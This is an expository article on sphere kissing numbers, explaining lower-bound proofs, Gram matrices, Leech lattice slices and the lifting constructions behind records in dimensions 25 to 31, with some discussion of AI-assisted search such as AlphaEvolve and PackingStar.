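# The kissing number lower bounds found by PackingStar, dimension by dimension

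## What a kissing number is and how a lower bound is proved

The kissing number K(n) is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can touch one central sphere of the same size in n-dimensional space. The name comes from billiards, where two balls "kiss" when they touch. In the plane, the spheres are circles and K(2) = 6. Six coins fit exactly around a seventh of the same size, each touching both of its neighbours.

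In three dimensions the kissing number is 12, which took mathematicians far longer to prove. Twelve balls centred at the corners of a regular icosahedron can all touch a ball in the middle without touching one another. This leaves gaps, so pushing the twelve together might make room for one more. Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory reportedly argued about this in 1694, Newton for 12 and Gregory for 13, though the story may be apocryphal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’*. Newton's number is right, but Pfender and Ziegler (2004) remark in *Kissing Numbers, Sphere Packings, and Some Unexpected Proofs* that it is a close call. Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden gave the first detailed proof in 1953.

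Nobody can picture the arrangement above three dimensions, but coordinates are enough to define it. A point in n dimensions is a list of n numbers, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between two points, and a sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre.

### From touching spheres to cosines

Let every sphere have radius 1, with the central one at the origin. A sphere that touches it has its centre at distance 2 from the origin. Two outer spheres do not overlap exactly when their centres are at least 2 apart. The origin and the two centres then form a triangle with two sides of length 2 and a third side of length 2 or more, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees.

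The two centres are 2x and 2y, where x and y are vectors of length 1 that point to the places of contact. The squared distance between the centres is 8 − 8(x·y), where the inner product x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. It is at least 4 exactly when x·y ≤ 1/2. For vectors of length 1, the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 60 degrees is 1/2, so this condition means that the angle is at least 60 degrees.

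Every step is reversible, so the problem can be stated without spheres. K(n) is the largest number of unit vectors in n dimensions such that every two distinct vectors have cosine at most 1/2. A set of vectors that meets this condition is called a kissing configuration. In the plane, seven vectors are too many, because some two neighbours would be at most 360/7 degrees apart, about 51, and their cosine would exceed 1/2.

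### Lower bounds and upper bounds

To prove that K(n) is at least N, it is enough to write down N unit vectors in n dimensions and check that every pair is at least 60° apart. Takhanov and Yun (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, state that every explicit kissing configuration gives a lower bound equal to its size.

Dimension 4 has an example small enough to check by hand. It uses all vectors with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and two equal to 0. There are 6 ways to place the nonzero coordinates and 4 ways to choose their signs, which makes 24 vectors. Each has squared length 2, and two different ones have inner product at most 1. Scaling them to length 1 divides the inner products by 2, so no cosine exceeds 1/2 and K(4) ≥ 24. The same construction in dimension 5 gives 10 × 4 = 40 vectors, which is the best lower bound known there.

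A configuration of N vectors has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 276 for 24 vectors and about 19 billion for the 196,560 vectors that appear below, so large cases require a computer or an argument from symmetry. Rounding also needs care, because many pairs in a good configuration are exactly at the limit of 1/2 and a small error could hide an overlap. Authors use whole-number arithmetic where the coordinates allow it, as Kamenetsky (2026) did in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* for configurations of more than 52 million vectors. Takhanov and Yun knew their rotations only to finitely many decimals, so they proved explicit bounds on the resulting error. The validity of the proof does not depend on how the vectors were found.

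An arrangement with no room for another sphere may not be the largest. For example, five coins spaced evenly around a central coin leave no gap wide enough for another, but six fit if each touches the next. Proving an upper bound, that K(n) is at most some number M, therefore takes a different kind of argument, which must rule out every arrangement of M + 1 spheres, including those nobody has thought of.

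Vallentin (2025), in *Conic optimization for extremal geometry*, shows how much harder it is to rule out thirteen balls than to check that twelve fit by writing the thirteen-ball problem as a single formula. The formula is true if there are 39 real numbers (three coordinates for each of 13 vectors) that satisfy 13 equations for the lengths and 78 inequalities for the pairs. A general algorithm for deciding such formulas has existed since Alfred Tarski's work around 1930, but Vallentin judges this instance far beyond current computers. Checking that a given set of twelve balls fits takes 66 inner products of three-coordinate vectors.

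The kissing number is known exactly for six dimensions, where the lower and upper bounds are equal: K(1) = 2, K(2) = 6, K(3) = 12, K(4) = 24, K(8) = 240 and K(24) = 196,560. According to *A survey on the kissing numbers* (Boyvalenkov, Dodunekov and Musin, 2015), Vladimir Levenshtein, and independently Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane, settled dimensions 8 and 24 in 1979, and Oleg Musin settled dimension 4 in 2003. Kamenetsky's paper of November 2026 still lists the same six dimensions.

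In all other dimensions, the best known lower and upper bounds differ. Dimension 5 is the smallest open case, with K(5) between 40 and 44. For dimension 17, *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024) lists a lower bound of 5,730 and an upper bound of 10,978, which is nearly twice as large. An improved lower bound in one of these dimensions proves that the old bound was below the true kissing number, but it doesn't show how close the new bound is.

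### The Gram matrix

The cosine condition concerns only pairs, so it is natural to record a configuration by its pairs. The Gram matrix of N unit vectors is the N by N table whose entry in row i and column j is the cosine between vector i and vector j. For the six coins, take the unit vectors v1 to v6 at angles of 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. Their Gram matrix is:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
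|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| v2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| v3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| v4 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| v5 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| v6 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are 1, because each vector makes an angle of zero with itself, and no other entry exceeds 1/2. The rank of the matrix gives the number of dimensions the vectors span. The third row equals the second minus the first, since v3 = v2 − v1, and the remaining rows are also combinations of the first two. The matrix therefore has rank 2, so the hexagon fits in two dimensions.

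Every Gram matrix is also positive semidefinite. This means that it is symmetric and that, for any numbers c1, …, cN, multiplying the entry in row i and column j by ci times cj and adding up the results never gives a negative total. The total cannot be negative because it is the squared length of the vector c1v1 + … + cNvN. This condition excludes tables that no set of vectors could produce. For example, three unit vectors cannot be pairwise opposite, because their mutual cosines would all be −1, and with every c equal to 1 the total would be 3 − 6 = −3.

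These conditions are also sufficient. Ma, Tao and colleagues (2025) note in *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that any symmetric positive semidefinite matrix with ones on the diagonal, all other entries at most 1/2 and rank at most n comes from a kissing configuration in n dimensions. One can therefore build the table of cosines first and work out the coordinates afterwards.

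The hexagon's Gram matrix also shows a pattern used in constructions above dimension 24. The vectors v1, v3 and v5 form an equilateral triangle, and so do v2, v4 and v6. The cosine between any two vectors in the same triangle is −1/2, and every entry of 1/2 or −1 is the cosine between a vector in one triangle and a vector in the other. At most three vectors can have all their mutual cosines at −1/2 or below. For k such vectors, the entries of the Gram matrix sum to at most k − k(k − 1)/2, which is negative when k is 4 or more, but the sum can't be negative because it equals the squared length of the vectors' sum.

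Sums over the Gram matrix also give upper bounds, by a method that Philippe Delsarte developed in the early 1970s. The method is easiest to see in the plane. Suppose that N unit vectors at angles θ1, …, θN form a kissing configuration. The polynomial f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)²(t − 1/2) is zero at the off-diagonal cosines of the hexagon and is never positive between −1 and 1/2. If we apply f to every entry of the Gram matrix and add the results, each of the N diagonal entries contributes f(1) = 9/4 and every other entry contributes zero or less, so the total is at most 9N/4.

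The same total also has a lower limit. In terms of the angle,

f(cos θ) = 3/8 + (3/4) cos θ + (5/8) cos 2θ + (3/8) cos 3θ + (1/8) cos 4θ.

For each whole number k, the sum of cos k(θi − θj) over all i and j is the squared length of the sum of the vectors (cos kθi, sin kθi), so it cannot be negative. All the coefficients are positive, so the total is at least the constant term's contribution, 3N²/8. Hence 3N²/8 ≤ 9N/4, and N ≤ 6. This bound holds for every arrangement because the proof does not depend on where the N vectors are.

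In higher dimensions, the Gegenbauer polynomials replace the cosines of multiple angles. The method rarely gives an exact answer there. In dimension 4, no choice of polynomial gives a bound below 25, and Musin had to modify the method to reach 24. In dimensions 8 and 24 the method gives the exact answer, with proofs that Musin (2009), in *Positive definite functions in distance geometry*, calls technically easier than all known proofs in dimension 3.

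### The Leech lattice vectors

A lattice is a regular grid of points in which the sum and difference of any two points are also in the grid. The shortest nonzero vectors of any lattice, scaled to length 1, form a kissing configuration. If u and v are two different vectors of this shortest length, then u − v is also a nonzero lattice vector, so it is at least as long as u, and the angle between u and v is therefore at least 60 degrees.

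In dimension 24 the Leech lattice, which John Leech constructed in the 1960s, has 196,560 shortest vectors. In the coordinates that Pfender and Ziegler use, each has squared length 32, and they come in three shapes:

- 97,152 vectors have eight coordinates equal to ±2, with an even number of minus signs, and sixteen zeros. The eight positions come from a fixed list of 759 sets.
- 1,104 vectors have two coordinates equal to ±4, in any two positions and with any signs, and zeros elsewhere.
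- 98,304 vectors have one coordinate equal to ±3 and twenty-three equal to ±1, with restrictions on the signs.

The inner product of any two of these vectors is a multiple of 8. It cannot be 24, because the difference of the two vectors would then have squared length 32 + 32 − 48 = 16, and the lattice has no vector that short. It cannot be −24, because their sum would then have the same squared length. The possible inner products are therefore 0, ±8, ±16 and ±32. Dividing by 32 gives the possible cosines, which are 0, ±1/4, ±1/2 and ±1, where 1 is the cosine of a vector with itself.

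So K(24) ≥ 196,560. Delsarte's method gives exactly the same number as an upper bound, using a polynomial chosen as it was for the hexagon, with single zeros at −1 and 1/2 and double zeros at −1/2, ±1/4 and 0. PackingStar, the search system of Ma and colleagues, also used the 196,560 vectors to build the configurations that improved the lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31.

### Antipodal and rational configurations, and tighter angles

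A configuration is antipodal if, for every vector v in it, −v is also in it. The hexagon is antipodal, but an equilateral triangle is not. The Leech lattice vectors are also antipodal, since a lattice that contains v also contains −v.

A configuration is rational if all its pairwise cosines are rational numbers, that is, fractions of whole numbers. Its coordinates can be irrational. The hexagon has vectors with the coordinate √3/2, but it is rational because its cosines are ±1/2 and −1. Twelve balls around a thirteenth can form either a rational or an irrational configuration. The icosahedron is irrational because its cosines include ±1/√5, about ±0.447. The twelve vectors with two coordinates ±1 and one coordinate 0, scaled to length 1, form a rational configuration with cosines 0, ±1/2 and −1. Cohn and Li's large configurations in dimensions 19 to 21 also include an irrational cosine, √(2/n),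 where n is the dimension.

The generalized kissing number K(n, α) replaces the cosine limit of 1/2 with α. It is the largest number of unit vectors in n dimensions with all pairwise cosines at most α, so K(n, 1/2) is the ordinary K(n). Boyvalenkov, Dodunekov and Musin write A(n, s) for the same quantity. A smaller α requires a larger minimum angle between the vectors, about 70.5 degrees for α = 1/3, 75.5 for 1/4 and 78.5 for 1/5. Ma and colleagues call these cases double-sphere, triple-sphere and quadruple-sphere kissing, respectively.

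The value 1/3 arises when several spheres touch two central spheres that also touch each other. From the center of one central sphere, the unit vector x toward each outer sphere makes an angle of exactly 60 degrees with the direction to the other central sphere. Subtracting the component of x along that direction leaves a remainder of squared length 3/4. The inner product of two remainders is at most 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so the cosine of the angle between them is at most 1/3. The remainders lie in a space with one dimension fewer. In ordinary space this is a plane, where at most five directions can be at least 70.5 degrees apart, so at most five balls can touch both of two touching balls. Repeating the step gives 1/4 for three mutually touching central spheres and 1/5 for four.

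## The record table up to 2025, and the count of six advances in fifty years

When Ma and colleagues published the first PackingStar preprint in November 2025, the lower bounds they set out to beat were from six months to more than a century old. Henry Cohn of MIT keeps the standard table of kissing number records. The values below are those Ma and colleagues list as the best known before their own. The newest, in dimension 11, came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve search programs.

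| Dimension | Best lower bound | Who set it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (exact) | classical |
| 2 | 6 (exact) | classical |
| 3 | 12 (exact) | classical |
| 4 | 24 (exact) | classical |
| 5 | 40 | Korkine and Zolotareff, 1870s |
| 6 | 72 | Korkine and Zolotareff, 1870s |
| 7 | 126 | Korkine and Zolotareff, 1870s |
| 8 | 240 (exact) | Korkine and Zolotareff, 1870s |
| 9 | 306 | Leech and Sloane, 1971 |
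| 10 | 510 | Ganzhinov, 2022 |
| 11 | 593 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 |
| 12 | 840 | Leech and Sloane, 1971 |
| 13 | 1,154 | Zinoviev and Ericson, 1999 |
| 14 | 1,932 | Ganzhinov, 2022 |
| 15 | 2,564 | Leech and Sloane, 1971 |
| 16 | 4,320 | Barnes and Wall, 1959 |
| 17 | 5,730 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 18 | 7,654 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 19 | 11,692 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 20 | 19,448 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
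| 21 | 29,768 | Cohn and Li, 2024 |
| 22 | 49,896 | Leech, 1967 |
| 23 | 93,150 | Leech, 1967 |
| 24 | 196,560 (exact) | Leech, 1967 |
| 25 | 197,048 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 26 | 198,512 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 27 | 199,976 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 28 | 204,368 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 29 | 208,272 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
| 30 | 219,984 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |
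| 31 | 232,874 | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 |

Of the 25 open dimensions, nine still had a record from 1971 or earlier: dimensions 5, 6, 7, 9, 12, 15, 16, 22 and 23.

### Leech's slices and the codes of 1971

Until 2024, the records in dimensions 17 to 24 all came from the Leech lattice. John Leech constructed it in 1967 from an error-correcting code that NASA later used to communicate with its Voyager probes (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The lattice's 196,560 shortest vectors gave the record in dimension 24, and slices through them gave the records in dimensions 17 to 23.

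A slice keeps only the vectors perpendicular to one or more chosen directions. For example, a vector is perpendicular to the Leech lattice vector with 4 in its first two coordinates and 0 elsewhere exactly when its own first two coordinates add up to zero. Among the three shapes of Leech lattice vectors, this holds for 47,168 of those with eight entries ±2, 926 of those with two entries ±4 and 45,056 of those with an entry ±3, for a total of 93,150. These vectors all lie in a 23-dimensional space, and slicing does not change the angles between them, so K(23) ≥ 93,150. Slicing with two directions leaves 49,896 vectors in dimension 22. Adding more directions gives 27,720 in dimension 21, 17,400 in dimension 20, 10,668 in dimension 19, 7,398 in dimension 18 and 5,346 in dimension 17.

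The value for dimension 19 is easy to misprint as 10,688, but a direct count settles it. Cohn and Li describe the same configuration in coordinates that make the count short. They start from the 759 sets of eight positions that also appear in the Leech lattice, any two of which share at most four positions. Keeping only the sets that avoid five chosen positions leaves 78 sets on the other 19. The configuration then has two kinds of vector:

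- Vectors with two coordinates equal to ±2 and zeros elsewhere. There are 171 pairs of positions and 4 choices of sign, which makes 684.
- Vectors with ±1 on one of the 78 sets, an even number of minus signs, and zeros elsewhere. Each set allows 128 choices of sign, which makes 9,984.

The sum is 10,668. A table that prints 10,688 has one digit wrong, since 10,688 − 684 is not a multiple of 128.

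In 1971, Leech and Neil Sloane showed more generally how to make sphere packings from error-correcting codes. A small version of the idea uses sets of four positions, where any two sets share at most two positions. The configuration consists of the 2n vectors with a single nonzero coordinate, ±2, and, for each set, the 16 vectors with ±1 in its four positions and 0 elsewhere. Every vector has squared length 4, so the configuration is valid if any two different vectors have inner product at most 2. A vector with a ±2 entry has inner product at most 2 with any other vector. Two vectors on different sets share at most two positions, so their inner product is also at most 2. Two vectors on the same set differ in at least one sign, so their inner product is at most 3 − 1 = 2.

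With m sets, this construction gives 2n + 16m vectors. Choosing 14 sets in dimension 8 gives 240, the exact kissing number. The best choices in dimensions 9 and 12 have 18 and 51 sets and give 306 and 840 vectors, both still records in November 2025. Using 30 sets in dimension 10 gives 500, and using 35 in dimension 11 gives 582; these were the records until 2022. Leech and Sloane used more elaborate codes to get 1,130 vectors in dimension 13, 1,582 in dimension 14 and 2,564 in dimension 15.

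### Dimensions 25 to 31 from 1982 to 2016

Above dimension 24, mathematicians built on the Leech lattice. In 1982 John Conway and Sloane published a study of laminated lattices, in which copies of a lattice lie in parallel layers, stacked as closely as possible. In dimension 25 each layer is a copy of the Leech lattice. A sphere touches 196,560 others in its own layer and 48 in each of the layers above and below, for a total of 196,656.

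These records stood for 29 years, until Cohn, Yang Jiao, Abhinav Kumar and Salvatore Torquato improved all seven in *Rigidity of Spherical Codes* (2011). They were studying which kissing configurations are jammed, meaning that the only possible continuous motion is rotating the whole arrangement. The best configurations known in dimensions 25 to 31 turned out not to be jammed, which suggested that they had wasted space. The four replaced some Leech lattice vectors with several copies tilted into the extra dimensions, a technique called lifting. In 2016, Kenz Kallal, Tomoka Kan and Eric Wang used the same method and found larger sets of vectors to lift.

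| Dimension | Laminated lattices, 1982 | Cohn, Jiao, Kumar and Torquato, 2011 | Gain | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 196,656 | 197,040 | 384 | 197,048 | 8 |
| 26 | 196,848 | 198,480 | 1,632 | 198,512 | 32 |
| 27 | 197,142 | 199,912 | 2,770 | 199,976 | 64 |
| 28 | 197,736 | 204,188 | 6,452 | 204,368 | 180 |
| 29 | 198,506 | 207,930 | 9,424 | 208,272 | 342 |
| 30 | 200,046 | 219,008 | 18,962 | 219,984 | 976 |
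| 31 | 202,692 | 230,872 | 28,180 | 232,874 | 2,002 |

The change of method in 2011 raised the lower bounds far more than its refinement in 2016 did. In dimension 25, the refinement added only eight spheres, an increase of 0.004 percent.

### Dimensions 10, 11, 13 and 14

In 1999 Victor Zinoviev and Thomas Ericson raised the records in dimensions 13 and 14 by 24 spheres each, from 1,130 to 1,154 and from 1,582 to 1,606. According to Ma and colleagues, the 1,154-sphere configuration can be made by slightly changing the coordinates of some spheres in the 1,130-sphere configuration of 1971. Some of its cosines are irrational, whereas those of the 1971 configuration are all rational.

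Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral student in Finland, raised three records in 2022, from 500 to 510 spheres in dimension 10, from 582 to 592 in dimension 11, and from 1,606 to 1,932 in dimension 14, a 20 percent gain. In *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an article from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT), he attributes the results to narrowing his search to highly symmetric arrangements.

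A symmetry group here is a finite set of rotations and reflections in which doing one after another always gives a member of the set. Applying every member of the group to one starting vector produces a set of vectors called an orbit. For example, the 24 vectors from dimension 4 in the previous section are the orbit of (1, 1, 0, 0) under the group of all ways to reorder the four coordinates and change their signs.

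Orbits reduce the number of angles to check. Rotations and reflections preserve angles, so if one vector in an orbit is at least 60 degrees from all the others, every vector in the orbit is too. The 24 vectors therefore need 23 comparisons instead of 276.

Using orbits reduces the work of searching even more. A list of 1,932 vectors in dimension 14 has 27,048 coordinates, and a computer that adjusts them all freely has little chance of reaching a good arrangement. An orbit depends only on the group and the 14 coordinates of one starting vector. Requiring some members of the group to leave that vector in place narrows the choice further. It also keeps the orbit small enough to have wide angles, because the size of the orbit equals the size of the group divided by the number of members that leave the vector in place. The candidates come from representation theory, the branch of mathematics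 that describes how a given group can act on n-dimensional space. A configuration can also combine several orbits of the same group.

A search that assumes a symmetry can't find better arrangements that lack it. Ganzhinov did not think the dimension 11 record was close to the true maximum, and told HIIT that it could go well beyond 600. By 2026, Cohn and Li listed a lower bound of 604 for that dimension, found with AI models.

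### Changes of sign in dimensions 17 to 21

Cohn and Li were the first to improve on Leech in dimensions 17 to 21, after 57 years.

| Dimension | Leech, 1967 | Cohn and Li, 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5,346 | 5,730 | 384 |
| 18 | 7,398 | 7,654 | 256 |
| 19 | 10,668 | 11,692 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 17,400 | 19,448 | 2,048 |
| 21 | 27,720 | 29,768 | 2,048 |

In dimensions 19 to 21, they began with the two kinds of vector counted above for dimension 19, but on each set of eight positions they used an odd number of minus signs instead of the even number in Leech's configuration. The number of vectors stays the same. The vectors are still far enough apart for the same reason, since two different sign patterns with an odd number of minus signs also differ in at least two places. However, the new configuration has gaps that the old one lacks.

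Dimension 20 shows why. All the vectors have squared length 8, so inner products may not exceed 4. Suppose a new vector v has 20 coordinates, each equal to plus or minus √(8/20), about 0.632, and an even number of minus signs on each of the 130 sets of eight positions (all plus signs will do). An old vector w has ±1 on one of these sets. In Leech's version, w also has an even number of minus signs there, so the signs of v and w can agree in all eight places and the inner product can reach 8 × 0.632, or about 5.06, which is too large. In the odd version, w has an odd number of minus signs, so the two must disagree in at least one place and the inner product is at most (7 − 1) × 0.632, about 3.79. The inner product of v with the vectors that have two entries ±2 is at most 4 × 0.632, about 2.53, so v fits.

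In n dimensions the corresponding limit is 6√(8/n), which is at most 4 in dimensions 18 and above. With an even number of minus signs, the limit would be 8√(8/n), which is too large in every dimension below 32.

One extra vector would have set a record in dimensions 19 to 21. To add many, Cohn and Li needed sign patterns that also differ enough from one another. If two of the new vectors differ in d signs, their inner product is 8 − 16d/n, which is at most 4 when d is at least n/4. In dimension 20, any two patterns must therefore differ in at least five places. The Golay code, the error-correcting code behind the Leech lattice, supplies 1,024 suitable patterns in dimension 19 and 2,048 each in dimensions 20 and 21, and the lower bounds rose by exactly these amounts.

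The method works in only a few dimensions. In dimension 22 the starting configuration has 43,164 vectors, against Leech's 49,896. The Golay code has 4,096 suitable patterns, which would bring the total to 47,260, still short of the record. In dimension 18 the starting configuration is also too small, with 6,500 vectors against 7,398.

Cohn and Li therefore used a different method in dimensions 17 and 18. They started from a 16-dimensional configuration of 4,320 vectors, again with odd numbers of minus signs, and extended it to 5,346 vectors in dimension 17, as many as in Leech's configuration. A computation shows that Leech's configuration has no hole deep enough for another sphere. The odd version has 2,048 candidate positions, 1,024 on each side of the 16-dimensional slice. Many of these are too close together to use at once, so at most 192 fit on each side. Both sides can hold 192 at the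 same time, which gives the 384 additional spheres.

The proof needs no computer, though Cohn and Li also published the coordinates with code to check them. They showed that their configurations are not slices of the Leech lattice vectors, because some cosines between their vectors, such as √(2/n), never occur between Leech lattice vectors. A search limited to such slices would therefore have missed them.

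### AlphaEvolve's 593rd sphere

The last and smallest advance before PackingStar came in May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had raised the lower bound in dimension 11 from 592 to 593. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a collection of programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for the next round.

DeepMind published the configuration as 593 points with whole-number coordinates, not all at the same distance from the origin. The points give a kissing configuration if no two of them are closer together than the farthest point is from the origin. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two of the points, the side between the two points is then at least as long as the other sides. No angle in the triangle is therefore larger than the one at the origin, which must be at least 60 degrees. A computer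 can check the distances without rounding because their squares are whole numbers.

### Seven advances, or six

When PackingStar's results were announced in February 2026, Wang Chun (2026) wrote in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that the field had made only seven substantive advances in the past 50 years ("过去50年,该领域仅7次实质性进展"). The article, *人工智能助力 中国团队攻克经典数学难题* ("With AI's help, a Chinese team cracks a classic mathematical problem"), neither lists the seven nor limits the count to certain dimensions. The number probably comes from the team, since Simon Wang's slides *Kissing Number & PackingStar* (2026), which draw on a Peking University video about the project, also give "about 7".

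Seven advances since 1976 have raised lower bounds on kissing numbers in dimensions below 32. They are the laminated lattices (1982) and the results of Zinoviev and Ericson (1999), Cohn and three co-authors (2011), Kallal, Kan and Wang (2016), Ganzhinov (2022), Cohn and Li (2024), and AlphaEvolve (2025). Leech and Sloane's work of 1971 is excluded because it came five years before the period begins. Seven would be much too low as a count of all progress on kissing numbers since 1976. Mathematicians have also found the exact values in dimensions 4, 8 and 24 and lowered many upper bounds, and in 1998 Yves Edel, Eric Rains and Sloane raised lower bounds in several dimensions from 32 upward.

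AlphaEvolve is the most likely of the seven to have been left out of the count of six. Wang Chun then describes its result as an optimization at a single point, dimension 11, by a method that is hard to generalize. On this reading, "substantive" would mean an advance in more than one dimension, and the other six all qualify. Excluding AlphaEvolve would also leave six advances made without AI, a natural group to compare PackingStar with.

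The introduction to the preprint by Ma and colleagues suggests a different set of six. It mentions lattice constructions in general and refers to every advance on the list except the laminated lattices. The 1982 records still seem substantial, since they covered seven dimensions and lasted until 2011.

One could also drop the 2016 advance because it refined the 2011 method rather than introducing a new one. "Substantive" would then mean a new kind of construction, and AlphaEvolve's extra sphere might not qualify. The same standard would count against PackingStar's result in dimension 25, which gained eight spheres by finding a larger set of Leech lattice vectors to lift, the same way Kallal, Kan and Wang had gained eight.

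The count is more accurate than the accompanying claims about method. Wang Chun writes that the methods behind the seven advances were hard to transfer and reuse, and the slides add that each advance used a completely different mathematical method. But the 2011 and 2016 records used the same method, and Ma and colleagues describe the earlier bounds in dimensions 25 to 31 as products of a common template. Ho also reused Cohn and Li's sign changes in 2026, combining them with a better code to reach 11,948 in dimension 19.

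The advances came faster and less evenly than "only seven in 50 years" suggests. Seventeen years passed between the first and the second, and twelve between the second and the third, but four of the seven came between 2016 and 2025. Most of them also covered several dimensions. Counting each dimension separately, the seven advances set 32 records, and they improved 16 of the 25 open dimensions below 32. Ganzhinov saw the same acceleration and told HIIT that his results were part of a broader wave.

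## How the 2011 and 2016 records in dimensions 25 to 31 were built

The 2011 and 2016 records both came from lifting, which replaces some of the Leech lattice vectors with several copies tilted into the extra dimensions.

### Loose spheres in the 1982 configurations

Cohn, Jiao and colleagues (2011), in *Rigidity of spherical codes*, gave two reasons to doubt that the 1982 records above dimension 24 were the best possible. First, the records grew slowly. The best configuration gains 103,410 spheres from dimension 23 to 24, but the 1982 records gained only 96 from 24 to 25 and 192 from 25 to 26. Second, single spheres in the 1982 configurations could move while all the others stayed in place.

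These configurations left many vectors free to move, as the one in dimension 25 shows. Scaled so that each vector has squared length 32, the 1982 configuration contains the 196,560 Leech lattice vectors, with 0 as their 25th coordinate, and 96 more vectors that have ±4 in the 25th coordinate and ±4 in one other. Two vectors touch when their inner product is 16. A Leech lattice vector with eight entries ±2 has inner product at most 8 with any of the 96, and one with an entry ±3 has at most 12, so these vectors touch only other Leech lattice vectors. Tilting one of them into the 25th dimension by a small angle θ multiplies its cosines with the other Leech lattice vectors by cos θ, which breaks all its contacts. In this way, 195,456 of the 196,560 Leech lattice vectors can be moved, one at a time.

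Cohn and colleagues first kept all the Leech lattice vectors in place and looked for better positions for the extra spheres. A computer search found room for 70 on each side of the 24-dimensional space, raising the total from 196,656 to 196,700. Delsarte's method showed that no more than 280 could fit on each side with all the Leech lattice vectors in place. Cohn and colleagues then reached 197,040 by removing some of those vectors and adding a larger number of new ones.

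### Lifting step by step

The vectors to remove must form a compatible subset, in which the cosine between any two vectors is at most 1/4. The only larger cosine between different Leech lattice vectors is 1/2, so this means that no two of the corresponding spheres touch.

In dimension 24 + k, each vector has 24 old coordinates and k new ones. A Leech lattice vector u becomes (u, 0), with zeros in all the new coordinates. Lifting then takes three steps:

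1. Choose a compatible subset S and remove its vectors.
2. Choose a set T of unit vectors in the new coordinates, either an opposite pair, with cosine −1, or an equilateral triangle, with cosines −1/2.
3. For every u in S and every t in T, add the vector (√(2/3)·u, √(1/3)·t).

The new vector has squared length 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. Each removed vector is replaced by two or three copies that have the same old coordinates but point in different directions in the new ones.

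The same construction works for several subsets at once if no two share a vector. Each subset S gets its own set T. The sets T must not overlap either, and together they form a kissing configuration in k dimensions.

The inner product of two lifted vectors, one made from u and t and the other from v and s, is (2/3)(u·v) + (1/3)(t·s). The largest possible values are:

| Pair of vectors | Old coordinates | New coordinates | Cosine at most |
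|---|---|---|---|
| Same t, different vectors of one subset | 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Same u, two corners of a triangle | 2/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Same u, opposite pair | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| One subset, both parts different | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Different subsets | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Lifted and untouched | √(2/3) × 1/2 | 0 | 1/√6, about 0.408 |

Two untouched vectors keep their old cosine, so no pair exceeds 1/2 and the result is a kissing configuration.

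The weights 2/3 and 1/3 are the only ones that work with triangles. If a is the old coordinates' share of the squared length, the new coordinates' share is 1 − a. Two lifted vectors with the same t then have cosine up to a/4 + (1 − a), which is at most 1/2 only if a is at least 2/3. Two copies of the same u on a triangle have cosine a − (1 − a)/2, which is at most 1/2 only if a is at most 2/3. An opposite pair allows any a from 2/3 to 3/4. In dimension 25, the single new coordinate has room only for an opposite pair, so the copies can sit anywhere from 30 to about 35.3 degrees above and below the 24-dimensional space. Takhanov and Yun used this freedom in 2026.

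Lifting removes |S| vectors, where |S| is the size of the subset, and adds |T| × |S|. The net gain is (|T| − 1) × |S|, so an opposite pair adds the size of the subset once and a triangle adds it twice. The full count is

196,560 + Σ (|T| − 1)·|S| + the number of auxiliary vectors,

where the sum runs over all the lifted subsets and the auxiliary vectors are any extra ones placed wholly in the new coordinates. In the 2011 theorem the 196,560 is missing from the printed formula, evidently by a slip, since the table of results includes it. If all the subsets have the same size, the sum is that size times a whole number, the multiplier.

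### Triangles, pairs and the multiplier

The multiplier is the number of vectors in the small kissing configuration in the new coordinates minus the number of parts it is divided into, so fewer parts give a larger multiplier. In dimension 26, for example, splitting the hexagon into three opposite pairs gives a multiplier of 3, while splitting it into two triangles gives 4.

The best configurations in 2, 4 and 6 dimensions split completely into triangles, because each has a symmetry that turns every vector by 60 degrees. Applying this symmetry repeatedly carries a vector around a regular hexagon, so the configuration splits into hexagons, each made of two triangles. In the 24-vector configuration from dimension 4, one such triangle is (1, 1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, −1, 0), before scaling.

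No symmetry of this kind exists in an odd number of dimensions, because every rotation there leaves some axis fixed. In 3, 5 and 7 dimensions, Cohn and colleagues therefore took a slice one dimension lower, split its vectors into triangles and divided the remaining vectors into opposite pairs. In 7 dimensions, the slice contains 72 of the 126 vectors, which form 24 triangles, and the other 54 vectors form 27 pairs.

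| Dimension | Vectors in the new coordinates | Triangles | Opposite pairs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 26 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 27 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
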